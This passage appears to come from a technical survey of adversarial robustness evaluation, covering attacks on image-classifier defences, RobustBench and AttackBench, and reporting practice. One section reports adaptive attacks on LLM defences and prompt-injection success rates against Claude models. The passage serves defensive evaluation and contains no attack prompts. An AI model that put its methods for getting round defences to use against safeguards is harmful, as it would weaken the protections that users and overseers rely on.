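*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 51 implementations of published image defences and on 24 defences rewritten as simple exercises. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but, by the paper's headline figure, only 13% of the published defences. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 13 exercises and 11 of the 51 published defences, or about 21%.

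Much of the difficulty lay in the code. The Claude 3.7 agent got only 31 of the 51 published defences to run in the form an attack needs, so half of its 40 failures came before it had attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. The Claude 3.7 agent made 22 defences differentiable and got FGSM to work on 13 and PGD on 11. When a defence's gradients pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a way around the problem, which is the step that Tramèr and colleagues thought needed human judgement.

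The success criterion is also rough. Free adversarial training has 86.11% clean accuracy and 41.47% under AutoAttack, so an agent that only ran AutoAttack would have "broken" it, although its published robust accuracy was less than five points too high. The network of Mądry and colleagues would have narrowly survived the same attack. A perfect score may be impossible because some defences really keep more than half of their clean accuracy.

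These figures date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because agents have become much more capable since. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised algorithms for attacking language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and argues that such automated research should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

### Averaging gradients over randomness

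Against a randomised defence, an attacker can use EOT, which averages the gradient over independent draws r₁, …, rₙ of the defence's randomness:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(x; rᵢ), y)

The noise in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the correct sign 54% of the time, the average of 20 draws 67%, and the average of 400 draws 98%. PGD can make progress with a 67% success rate per pixel because it combines thousands of pixels over many steps, but the computation per step grows in proportion to n.

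When a defence is randomised, restarting the attack is a poor substitute for averaging gradients over random draws, because each new run follows equally noisy gradients. ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues, randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its original evaluation used several restarts without averaging. Tramèr and colleagues ran the same kind of attack with 200 steps, and an adversarially trained version of ME-Net kept 50% accuracy. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random draws at each step, accuracy fell to 32%. The same architecture keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net had made the network less robust.

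Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomised defences in 2020. They averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and reported mean accuracy over five evaluations. They left out FAB because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo the error. For ME-Net with adversarial training, they measured a robust accuracy of 26.3% on 1,000 images, compared with the published 52.8%.

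Croce and Hein also tested JEM-10, a classifier that adjusts each image in ten partly random steps before classifying it. Because the randomness had little effect, they attacked a version without the random steps and reused the resulting images on JEM-10. This attack, which used no gradient averaging, reduced accuracy from the published 47.6% to 9.92%. A randomised defence can therefore have an inflated score for reasons unrelated to its randomness.

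An attack's strength also depends on what it averages. Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's outputs over the blends. An attack that ignored the defence left 63.4% accuracy. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which still left about 57%, because averaging failed perturbations mostly produced another failed perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending itself, using several random blends at every step. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

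### When restarts count random errors

One misclassification proves that an input is adversarial if the network is deterministic, but a randomised network may have made the error by chance. Suppose a model errs at random on 2% of queries, whatever the input. The chance of at least one error in 100 checks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An evaluator who ran 100 restarts would report about 13% robust accuracy, even if the attack returned the original image each time.

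Tramèr and colleagues found that a random attack on a classifier based on a generative model succeeded because the model's scores varied so much from one query to the next. Random perturbations with a few thousand tries per image brought its MNIST accuracy below 50%, which looked like a serious weakness to noise. But the model also misclassified unperturbed images 5–10% of the time when the researchers submitted the same image repeatedly.

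To correct this error, the evaluator lets the attack choose one final input per image, classifies that input many times with new random draws, and reports the average accuracy. The draws used to choose the input must be excluded because the attack selects inputs on which the classifier happened to do badly in those draws. In the 2% example, an image misclassified once in 100 checks during the attack would be misclassified in about 2% of new checks. With 1,000 new checks, the standard error of that image's error rate would be about 0.4 percentage points.

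Another option is to fix the random draws, which makes the model deterministic and restores the usual meaning of a restart. When Tramèr and colleagues did this to the generative classifier, its clean accuracy did not change, but their attack's success rate on MNIST rose from 90% to 100%. The earlier failures had therefore come from the model's randomness. Fixed draws help find faults in an attack, but they can overstate the risk if the deployed model makes new draws, because a perturbation may work only for the draws the attacker used to optimise it.

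If the threat model lets an attacker submit the same input repeatedly, counting an input as an error when the model misclassifies it in any of several checks can still be the right measure. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single evaluation underestimates the risk from repeated attempts. An evaluator who uses this measure has to check clean images the same number of times, so that readers can see how many errors occur without an attack.

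### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification combines randomness with a long computation, which makes it especially hard to attack correctly. A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. To purify an input x, the defence first adds random noise:

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise and is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation with it. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

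*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. The paper reported higher accuracy under Square Attack than under AutoAttack, and cited this as direct evidence that gradient masking was not a problem. This evidence is weak because Square Attack generally does badly on randomised models. In Croce and Hein's tests, an adapted Square Attack reduced one randomised ensemble's accuracy only from 82.39% on clean inputs to 78.61%, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 48.81%.

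Attackers had trouble computing the gradient through a diffusion-based purifier because ordinary software would have to store every denoising step in memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that most defence papers had therefore treated BPDA, which only approximates the purifier's gradient, as the strongest attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure to memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients, and adds loss terms for the intermediate steps.

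*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found a simpler explanation in how programs calculate the gradient. To save memory, programs recompute the denoising steps during this calculation, and every earlier program the paper examined did this incorrectly or incompletely. Some averaged too few random draws, and rounding could make a program recompute the steps at slightly different times from the originals. With corrected gradients and only ten attack steps, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier test. Both figures came from purifying each final image once.

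They then ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 8/255 and ten purifications per check. GDMP, a related defence, uses the original input to guide the denoising.

| Defence | An image counts as correct if | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | all ten predictions are right | 89.06% | 17.19% |
| DiffPure | the majority vote is right | 91.02% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | all ten predictions are right | 91.80% | 7.03% |
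| GDMP | the majority vote is right | 92.19% | 16.80% |

The clean column suggests that random errors explain little of the drop, but the control may be too lenient. The attack could succeed at any step, so an image that survived all 100 steps passed up to 1,000 checks, whereas the clean figure appears to rest on ten. At a random error rate of 0.2%, an image would fail at least one check 2% of the time with ten checks and 86% of the time with 1,000. Majority voting avoids this problem because six errors in ten would almost never happen by chance at that rate. The 39.45% figure is therefore more reliable, with a standard error of about three points, and it still shows that DiffPure loses most of its clean accuracy under attack.

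Attacks designed for purification defenses added little once the gradients were computed correctly. Against DiffPure with majority voting, the extra losses from *DiffAttack* left robust accuracy at 39.45%, the same as plain AutoAttack. The method of Wang and colleagues lowered it to 38.28%, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, their method did worse than the plain attack, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39%. These results support Tramèr and colleagues' preference for simple attacks.

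The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The input affects the result only through this guidance, but the designers' attack left out the gradient through it, and they reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient, used 128 purifications per check, and measured 25.78% under majority voting and 2.73% when every prediction had to be right.

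They also reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 3% under majority voting with an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. This attack limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual metric, rather than how much each pixel changes, so the result belongs to a different threat model and cannot replace the L∞ figures.

### One attempt or many?

Language models have no standard attack suite equivalent to AutoAttack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had reported rates near zero. As with restarts, the success rate within k attempts depends on both the rate after one attempt and how vulnerability varies across scenarios. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's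 Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

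Anthropic's 2026 system cards, published with new models, show how much the setting matters too. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, VentureBeat reported a success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. VentureBeat later reported that the card for Opus 4.8 gave 7.03% for single attempts in a coding environment and 2.09% with safeguards, but the two cards may have used attacks of different strength. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than for Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. With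 zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% for similar scenarios and the same attacker, and the result sets no limit on what a better attacker could do. Willison (2026) made the same point about a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and still advised against using such systems where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

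## What do leaderboards settle, and what do they leave out?

An adaptive attack gives the most trustworthy robustness figure for a single defence, but it takes expert work, and results from attacks built for different defences are hard to compare. A leaderboard evaluates every network with the same test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known leaderboard for image classifiers.

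### How RobustBench works

Each adversarial table on RobustBench fixes a dataset, a norm and a perturbation budget. The budget is 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in L∞ for CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier papers, which had kept them small enough that an allowed change should not alter an image's true class. Other tables rank networks by average accuracy on images with fog, blur and other common corruptions, where no attacker searches for the worst case.

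The attacker knows the whole network, and the standard test is AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues run it themselves on the weights that a defence's designers submit, so the designers have no attack settings to choose. Croce and colleagues also require a public paper describing the method. An entry can appear temporarily without weights if its designers have run AutoAttack, but it is labelled "unverified".

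RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence because no standard attack tests them reliably:

- Networks whose gradients are mostly zero, for example because they round the pixel values. Gradient-free attacks still work but are weaker, and BPDA has to be fitted to each defence.
- Randomised networks. Averaging gradients over random draws is sometimes not enough, and the prediction for one input can change between runs, so robust accuracy no longer has the same meaning.
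- Networks that run an optimisation loop on each input, since computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

Thermometer encoding, ME-Net and DiffPure all break at least one of these rules. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences usually make attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear. Since a defence can be missing from the leaderboard because it breaks a rule, its absence is not evidence against it.

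Each leaderboard entry shows its accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known robust accuracy", the lowest accuracy any attack has reached. Anyone may submit a stronger attack. AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues prompted this warning. Thirty restarts of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 7.40%, from 18.50% under AutoAttack.

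The choice between these two figures can decide a network's rank. Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query*, a test prompt for language models, contains a copy of the 2024 table for CIFAR-10 under L∞. In that table, the Stable Neural ODE network had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 71.28%. Its designers had added a new block to an existing robust network. Adversarial examples made with Auto-PGD on the existing network also fooled the new one. Counting these together with AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 64.20% and its rank to 12th. The existing network had 66.56% accuracy without the block. The block's apparent gain of almost five points probably came from making the network harder to attack directly.

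### The leading entries in 2026

In May 2026, the software package that Croce and colleagues publish with the leaderboard listed these leaders:

| Dataset and budget | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
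| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | Swin-L (Xu) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The package ranks networks by best known accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the AutoAttack figures and therefore named a different CIFAR-10 leader under L∞. That network uses MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's internal features after training. Its accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% in the package, where it ranks second. All six MeanSparse networks in the package are less accurate than an unmodified network of the same architecture, by 0.26 to 2.13 points. With stronger attacks included, the leaderboard provides no evidence that MeanSparse helps.

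The leaderboard has hardly grown since 2024. Carlini's copy contains 94 robust networks for CIFAR-10 under L∞. Bunzel counted 98 in July 2026, none dated later than 2024. The RobustBench team's website described the leaderboard as actively maintained in 2025. As of September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the team had last changed the code on 31 March and released the latest package on 11 April. The top entries are therefore a good record of published work up to 2024, but someone may have trained a more robust network since.

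The tables also make it hard to see how much clean accuracy networks lose when they are trained to be robust. They give each network's clean accuracy, but include only one ordinarily trained network for CIFAR-10, one for ImageNet and none for CIFAR-100. Bunzel found the clean accuracy of ordinary networks with exactly the same architecture for 90 of 186 entries. On average, the robust networks were 4.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under L2, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Some of the robust networks had extra training data, so adversarial training alone may reduce accuracy by more than these figures.

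### Ranking the attacks

New attacks are also hard to compare, because their designers often test them on one or two well-known networks, with their own settings and computation limits. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, instead ranked 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under equal conditions. They ran every implementation on five CIFAR-10 networks and the more promising ones on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the network counted the queries and kept the best adversarial example, in case the attack's own code returned a worse one.

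An attack's score depends on how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any attack in the pool found for the same images. No attack averaged 100% across the networks. On CIFAR-10, the best score was 97.6% under L∞ (targeted Auto-PGD) and 92.9% under L2. Other attacks in the pool therefore found smaller perturbations than the top-ranked attack on at least some images, which is a reason to combine attacks.

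Two implementations of the same attack can also perform very differently. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART makes five random starts by default, so it used up its queries before it could search for smaller perturbations. On ImageNet under L∞, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy loss and the library's version used DLR loss. The loss alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, since the two usually give robust accuracies within a few points of each other on adversarially trained networks.

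### From one figure to a curve

Scionis and colleagues extend this scoring from single attacks to sets of attacks, and use the results to rank defences. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation found that fools the network on image x, or zero if the network misclassifies the clean image. The robustness curve is then

ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

It starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as ε grows. A leaderboard figure is a single point on it.

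The attack frontier is the lowest curve that a whole pool of attacks can produce. To find it, the evaluator takes the smallest d(x) from any attack in the pool for each image. Suppose two attacks need the following perturbations, in pixel levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Attack B | 3 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Frontier | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 |

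At ε = 8, both attacks and the frontier leave 50% accuracy, so a test at that budget would show no difference between them.

The attack optimality index compares whole curves. Let ε_min be the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, S(a) the area under the curve of attack a up to that budget, and S* the area under the frontier. Then

index(a) = (ρ(0) · ε_min − S(a)) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − S*)

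The term ρ(0) · ε_min is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded. An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1.

The area under a curve up to ε_min equals the average of d(x), with any distance above ε_min counted as ε_min. In the example, ε_min is 12. Attack A's average is (2 + 6 + 9 + 12)/4 = 7.25 and the frontier's is 7, so A scores (12 − 7.25)/(12 − 7) = 0.95. Attack B scores 0.90.

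One very robust image can raise these scores towards 1. If both attacks needed 112 levels on image 4, ε_min would be 112 and A would score 0.997, even though it would still need one level more than the frontier on image 2. A score above 0.99 therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack is close to the frontier at the budgets people care about.

### Does the new method beat AutoAttack?

Scionis and colleagues chose their sets of attacks using 17 of their 30 robust networks and tested them on the other 13. The average index differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the choice was not overfitted to the first 17.

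The table compares their largest set, with 12,000 queries per image, to AutoAttack on the 13 test networks at the standard budgets.

| Norm | Average difference in robust accuracy | Networks on which the new set was at least as strong |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack | 5 of 13 |
| L2 | 1.5 points lower under the new set | 13 of 13 |
| L1 | 0.6 points lower under the new set | 10 of 13 |

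Under L∞, AutoAttack did slightly better and averaged at most 6,691 queries per image on any of these networks. The test favors AutoAttack, which searches at a single ε, while Scionis and colleagues chose their attacks to lower the whole curve. Their 12,000 queries also produce that curve, whereas AutoAttack has to run again for each new ε.

The L2 results give little reason to expect changes in RobustBench's L2 table, because RobustBench ranks networks under the threat model used in their training and none of the 13 test networks had been trained against L2 perturbations. The biggest gains, between 3.9 and 4.8 points, were on three ImageNet networks trained against L∞ perturbations. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks used to choose the attacks had been trained against L2 perturbations, one of them against L1 and L∞ as well, and on all five the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points.

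### How the budget changes the ranking

Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε and ranked the networks at each one. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted at least five places in the ranking across the range. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet networks shifted at least two places.

The ranking of two networks at one perturbation budget can reverse at a larger one, so a leaderboard that uses a single budget doesn't establish which network is more robust at others. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, a network by Wang and coauthors had 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one by Maini and coauthors had 58.9%. At larger L2 budgets, the network by Maini and coauthors was more accurate.

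Some changes in rank are unavoidable, because at very small budgets the ranking follows clean accuracy. Many of the 20 networks also had similar L2 accuracy. Six were between 64.2% and 67.3% at the standard budget, so a small change could move a network several places. The count of 17 therefore shows that exact ranks change easily, but not that the networks' relative robustness changes greatly.

Under L∞, Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of networks whose curves cross beyond the standard budget, both for ImageNet. Their figures suggest at least one more. They rank defences with a defence optimality index, which divides a network's average d(x) by the average for an imaginary network that does as well on each image as the best real one. A CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and coauthors scored 87.7% and one by Cui and coauthors 83.8%, but at 8/255 Cui's network was more accurate, at 67.9%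 against 66.7%. Cui's network probably also has the higher clean accuracy, since RobustBench lists it at 92.16% and none of Gowal's above 91.10%. To have the larger average, Gowal's network must overtake Cui's at some perturbation size, most likely beyond 8/255.

### How the norm changes the ranking

The choice of norm can matter more than the choice of ε. The table gives the ranks of six of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks on the defence optimality index. The L0 norm counts changed pixels.

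| Network | Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Rade, first version | L∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Rade, second version | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Jiang | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Zhong | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Each norm allows changes that the others forbid. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If an attacker spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly over them, each value changes by only about 2.3 levels out of 255, well below the 8 levels that the L∞ budget allows. If the attacker changes just one value, the same L2 budget allows a change of about 127 levels. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Adversarial training corrects the errors that its own attack finds, and an attack limited to one norm's budget never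 tries most of the changes allowed under another's.

A network's rank can change with the norm even when it was trained against several norms at once. Maini's network ranked near the top under L0 and L1 but 15th under L∞. The ImageNet rankings were more consistent. Three networks by Singh and coauthors, all trained against L∞ perturbations, were among the top four of ten under every norm.

### A fixed test or an adjustable one?

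The main argument for a fixed test such as AutoAttack is that it leaves designers nothing to tune. Many of the inflated figures from before 2020 came from designers who chose a step size, loss or number of steps that happened to suit their defence. A fixed test also lets readers compare a network from 2020 with one from 2024. One reason to fix ε, rather than average over the whole curve, is that the standard budgets are meant to preserve the true class. The defence optimality index gives equal weight to much larger changes, some of which might alter what a person sees. Averaging therefore still involves a choice about which budgets count.

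When a test is fixed, designers can end up with defences that suit it. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks partly to guard against this. A single figure is also a poor guide for anyone whose likely attackers would use a different budget or norm from the standard one.

Adjustable budgets can also save computation. Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence with 4,000 queries first. If its curve already lies below an established defence's 12,000-query curve, the evaluator can stop, because more queries can only lower the new defence's curve further. But both curves are upper bounds, so a stronger attack might still lower the established defence's curve below the new one's. The rankings changed little with the number of queries. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, the order of the defences was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

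The evidence favours keeping AutoAttack for ranking networks trained against L∞ perturbations at the usual budget, since the newer method finds no more errors there on average. Curves under several norms are clearly more informative for choosing a network to use against attackers whose budget or norm is uncertain.

The curves still depend on which attacks are in the pool. AutoAttack, which was outside the pool, found more errors than the 12,000-query set on eight of the 13 test networks under L∞. The defence index also depends on which networks are compared, because adding one very robust network could lower every other score. Scionis and colleagues have therefore published a fixed reference pool. Building the frontier also requires running every attack on the reference networks in advance, and the 12,000 queries do not include those runs.

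The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, though Scionis and colleagues say that others could be added. Without a gradient-free attack, the method has no equivalent of RobustBench's warning about Square Attack. AutoAttack's single figure would probably be more accurate than the curve on a network like the one from the masked TRADES run, where Square Attack found many errors that three gradient-based attacks had missed.

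## What should an evaluation report?

RobustBench fixes the norm, the budget and the attack, so readers can compare two of its results without further details. A paper that presents results from its own attack has to include those details. The best-known advice on what to report is the checklist Carlini and colleagues published in February 2019.

### The 2019 checklist

The checklist grew out of a shorter web page, Carlini's (2018) *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, which advised at least 1,000 attack steps and at least ten random starting points. Carlini later marked the page as out of date. The longer version relies less on fixed numbers and recommends doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't succeed more often.

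Carlini and colleagues sort their items roughly by severity:

| Level | Consequence of a mistake | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Common severe flaws | May invalidate the whole robustness claim | Precise threat model, adaptive attacks, public code and weights, clean accuracy, sanity tests, accuracy at several budgets, all attack settings |
| Common pitfalls | May hide that a defence is ineffective | Diverse attacks, gradient-free and transfer attacks, averaging over randomness, convergence, choice of settings, random starts, comparison with earlier work |
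| Special cases | Matters for fewer defences | Certificates, random noise, targeted and untargeted attacks, removing parts of the defence, testing new attacks on weak models, worst case per input |

The threat model comes first because it makes the robustness claim falsifiable. Without stated limits on the attacker, anyone can "break" a defence by replacing the whole image, or its designers can dismiss every successful attack as unfair. If the designers claim robustness within an L2 distance of 1.5, an L∞ attack that exceeds this distance does not refute the claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical value.

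Attack settings can change the success rate by orders of magnitude. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report both the final settings and how they chose them, since the selection process shows how far they adapted the attack to the defence.

The advice on convergence is based on the argument that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. For an L∞ budget of 8/255, white-box attacks with a step size of one pixel level usually converge within 1,000 steps, and often within 100. Black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries, and in one case a white-box attack needed a million steps.

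Random starts can reduce the perturbation an attack needs by about 10%. Carlini and colleagues don't require them in every experiment, but recommend trying them at least once to see whether the result changes.

Running several attacks helps only if the attacks differ. The basic iterative method, for example, is PGD without the random first step, so the two usually fail on the same images. A network can also overfit to the attack used in its training, so an evaluation needs at least one other attack.

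Public code and weights let other people find mistakes that the designers missed. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. Carlini and colleagues counted only about one paper that re-evaluates existing defences for every ten that propose new ones. They therefore ask designers to release the exact network they tested, with a one-line script that runs the complete defence on an input.

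Carlini and colleagues begin the "severe flaws" part of their list with a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. They call the items neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could satisfy all of them, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not. Carlini and colleagues included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several real evaluations, but they expected later evaluations to fail in other ways.

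### Guidelines or a fixed protocol?

Croce and Hein called the guidelines seminal, but found that even papers that tried to follow them could overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a test that works reliably without new settings for every defence, and designed AutoAttack as such a test.

Their experiments also show a weakness in the doubling test. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. Except with very small steps, the loss levelled off after a few iterations, and it ended below Auto-PGD's loss for every step size. An evaluator who doubled the number of steps would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the attack was strong enough.

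Croce and Hein are right that guidelines alone leave too much to designers, who have the most reason to stop testing early. A designer who tries three step sizes, sees no difference and moves on has arguably followed the checklist. Croce and Hein's re-test lowered nearly every published robustness figure without any tuning, which is hard to explain if designers had been tuning their attacks well. However, the re-test did not separate papers that had followed the guidelines from papers that had not, so it was not a controlled comparison.

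Carlini and colleagues are right that no fixed test is enough. Carlini made the same argument in 2018 using a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. Shifting by 14 places defeats any program written to undo the original cipher, but is no more secure. A defence can likewise defeat a fixed attack without being more robust. Some of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had largely withstood AutoAttack.

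The two positions are largely compatible. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences rather than the ultimate attack, and the checklist does not rule out starting with a fixed test. A sensible evaluation of a deterministic network runs AutoAttack first, then an attack designed for the defence, and reports both results.

### A reporting table

The table below describes an evaluation of a hypothetical CIFAR-10 network. "Checklist" marks entries that Carlini and colleagues ask for, at least in general terms. "Inferred" marks entries that the checklist does not spell out but follow from failures in later experiments or from simple arithmetic.

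| Entry | Invented example | Question it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm and ε | L∞, 8/255 | Which changes may the attacker make? | Checklist |
| Input scaling | Pixels from 0 to 1, normalisation inside the network | What are the units of ε? | Inferred |
| Loss | Margin loss | Which version of PGD is this? | Checklist |
| Steps | 100 per run | Did the attack have time to converge? | Checklist |
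| Step size | 2/255, fixed | How far can a pixel move in one run? | Checklist |
| Starts | 100 runs in total, uniform in the allowed set | Does the count include the first run, and how varied are the starts? | Number: checklist. Kind: inferred |
| Targets | Untargeted | Does any wrong class count as success? | Checklist |
| Point used | Any misclassified point in the run | Can the attack lose an error it has found? | Inferred |
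| Combining runs | Correct only if every run fails | Is this the joint result or the best single run? | Checklist |
| Randomness in the network | None | Could an error be due to chance? | Checklist |
| Seeds | 0 for the image sample, 1–100 for the runs | Can someone repeat the same test? | Inferred |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit | Could small probabilities round to zero? | Inferred |
| Queries per input | At most 20,100 | How much computation did the attack use? | Inferred |
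| Images tested | Random sample of 1,000 test images, 86.2% correct before the attack | What are the denominator and the sampling error? | Clean accuracy: checklist. Rest: inferred |
| Choice of checkpoint | Last training epoch | Did the test images influence which network was tested? | Inferred |
| Logit statistics | Clean margin: median 2.4, 99th percentile 8.1. No zero gradient entries | Could the gradient have vanished? | Inferred |
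| Code and weights | Public, with a one-line script | What did the written description leave out? | Checklist |

The query limit allows two queries for each of the 100 steps and one more to check the final point, or 201 per run.

Input scaling can greatly change the result. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. The SecML-Torch tutorial uses standard deviations of about 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and makes this step part of the model, so ε stays in ordinary pixel units. If an evaluator applied ε = 8/255 after the division instead, the attacker could change each original pixel by only about 1.6 levels out of 255, a fifth of the stated budget.

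The term "best point" is also ambiguous. Auto-PGD, as Croce and Hein describe it, returns the point with the highest loss. With cross-entropy loss, that point may be correctly classified even if another point in the run was misclassified. The evaluator should therefore count the attack as successful if any point in the run was misclassified, unless the network is randomised and may have erred by chance.

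Publishing the code lets readers catch errors in the written description. The SecML-Torch tutorial describes its model as a robust one from RobustBench, but its code loads a ResNet-20 from another collection. That network's accuracy falls from 95% to zero in the first PGD run, on 20 images with ε = 4/255. A reader who relied on the description would wrongly conclude that PGD had defeated a robust model.

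Naming a standard test shortens the table, because "AutoAttack, standard version" already fixes the losses, steps, step sizes, starts and targets. The evaluator still has to give the norm, budget, input scaling, precision, images, checkpoint and logit statistics, and say whether the network is randomised.

### Accuracy after 1, 10 and 100 runs

Results for the invented network could look like this:

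| Attacks so far | Images still correct | Accuracy | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 862 | 86.2% | |
| 1 run | 541 | 54.1% | 321 |
| 10 runs | 529 | 52.9% | 12 |
| 100 runs | 524 | 52.4% | 5 |
| 100 runs and AutoAttack | 506 | 50.6% | 18 |

The counts matter as much as the percentages. They show that 90 further runs broke only five images, while AutoAttack then broke another 18.

The figures for one and ten runs depend partly on which runs came first. An evaluator who completes all 100 runs on every image can remove this source of chance. If s of the 100 runs fool the network on an image, the probability that r runs chosen at random all fail is

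C(100 − s, r) / C(100, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r runs from n. Averaging this over all test images gives the expected accuracy after r runs, with the formula equal to zero when fewer than r runs failed and images misclassified before the attack counted as zero. If five of the 100 runs succeed on an image, for example, ten random runs will all miss the error 58% of the time. The drawback is cost, since the evaluator can no longer stop attacking an image after the first success.

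### Sampling error

If a network correctly classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images after an attack, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

A result of 52.9% on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of ±3.1 percentage points, which falls to ±1.0 on 10,000 images. Testing ten times as many images makes the estimate only about three times as precise.

These margins describe how well the sample represents all the images that could have been in the test set. If the evaluator only wants to estimate accuracy on a particular 10,000-image test set, a random sample of 1,000 gives a slightly smaller margin of ±2.9 points, and attacking all 10,000 leaves no sampling error.

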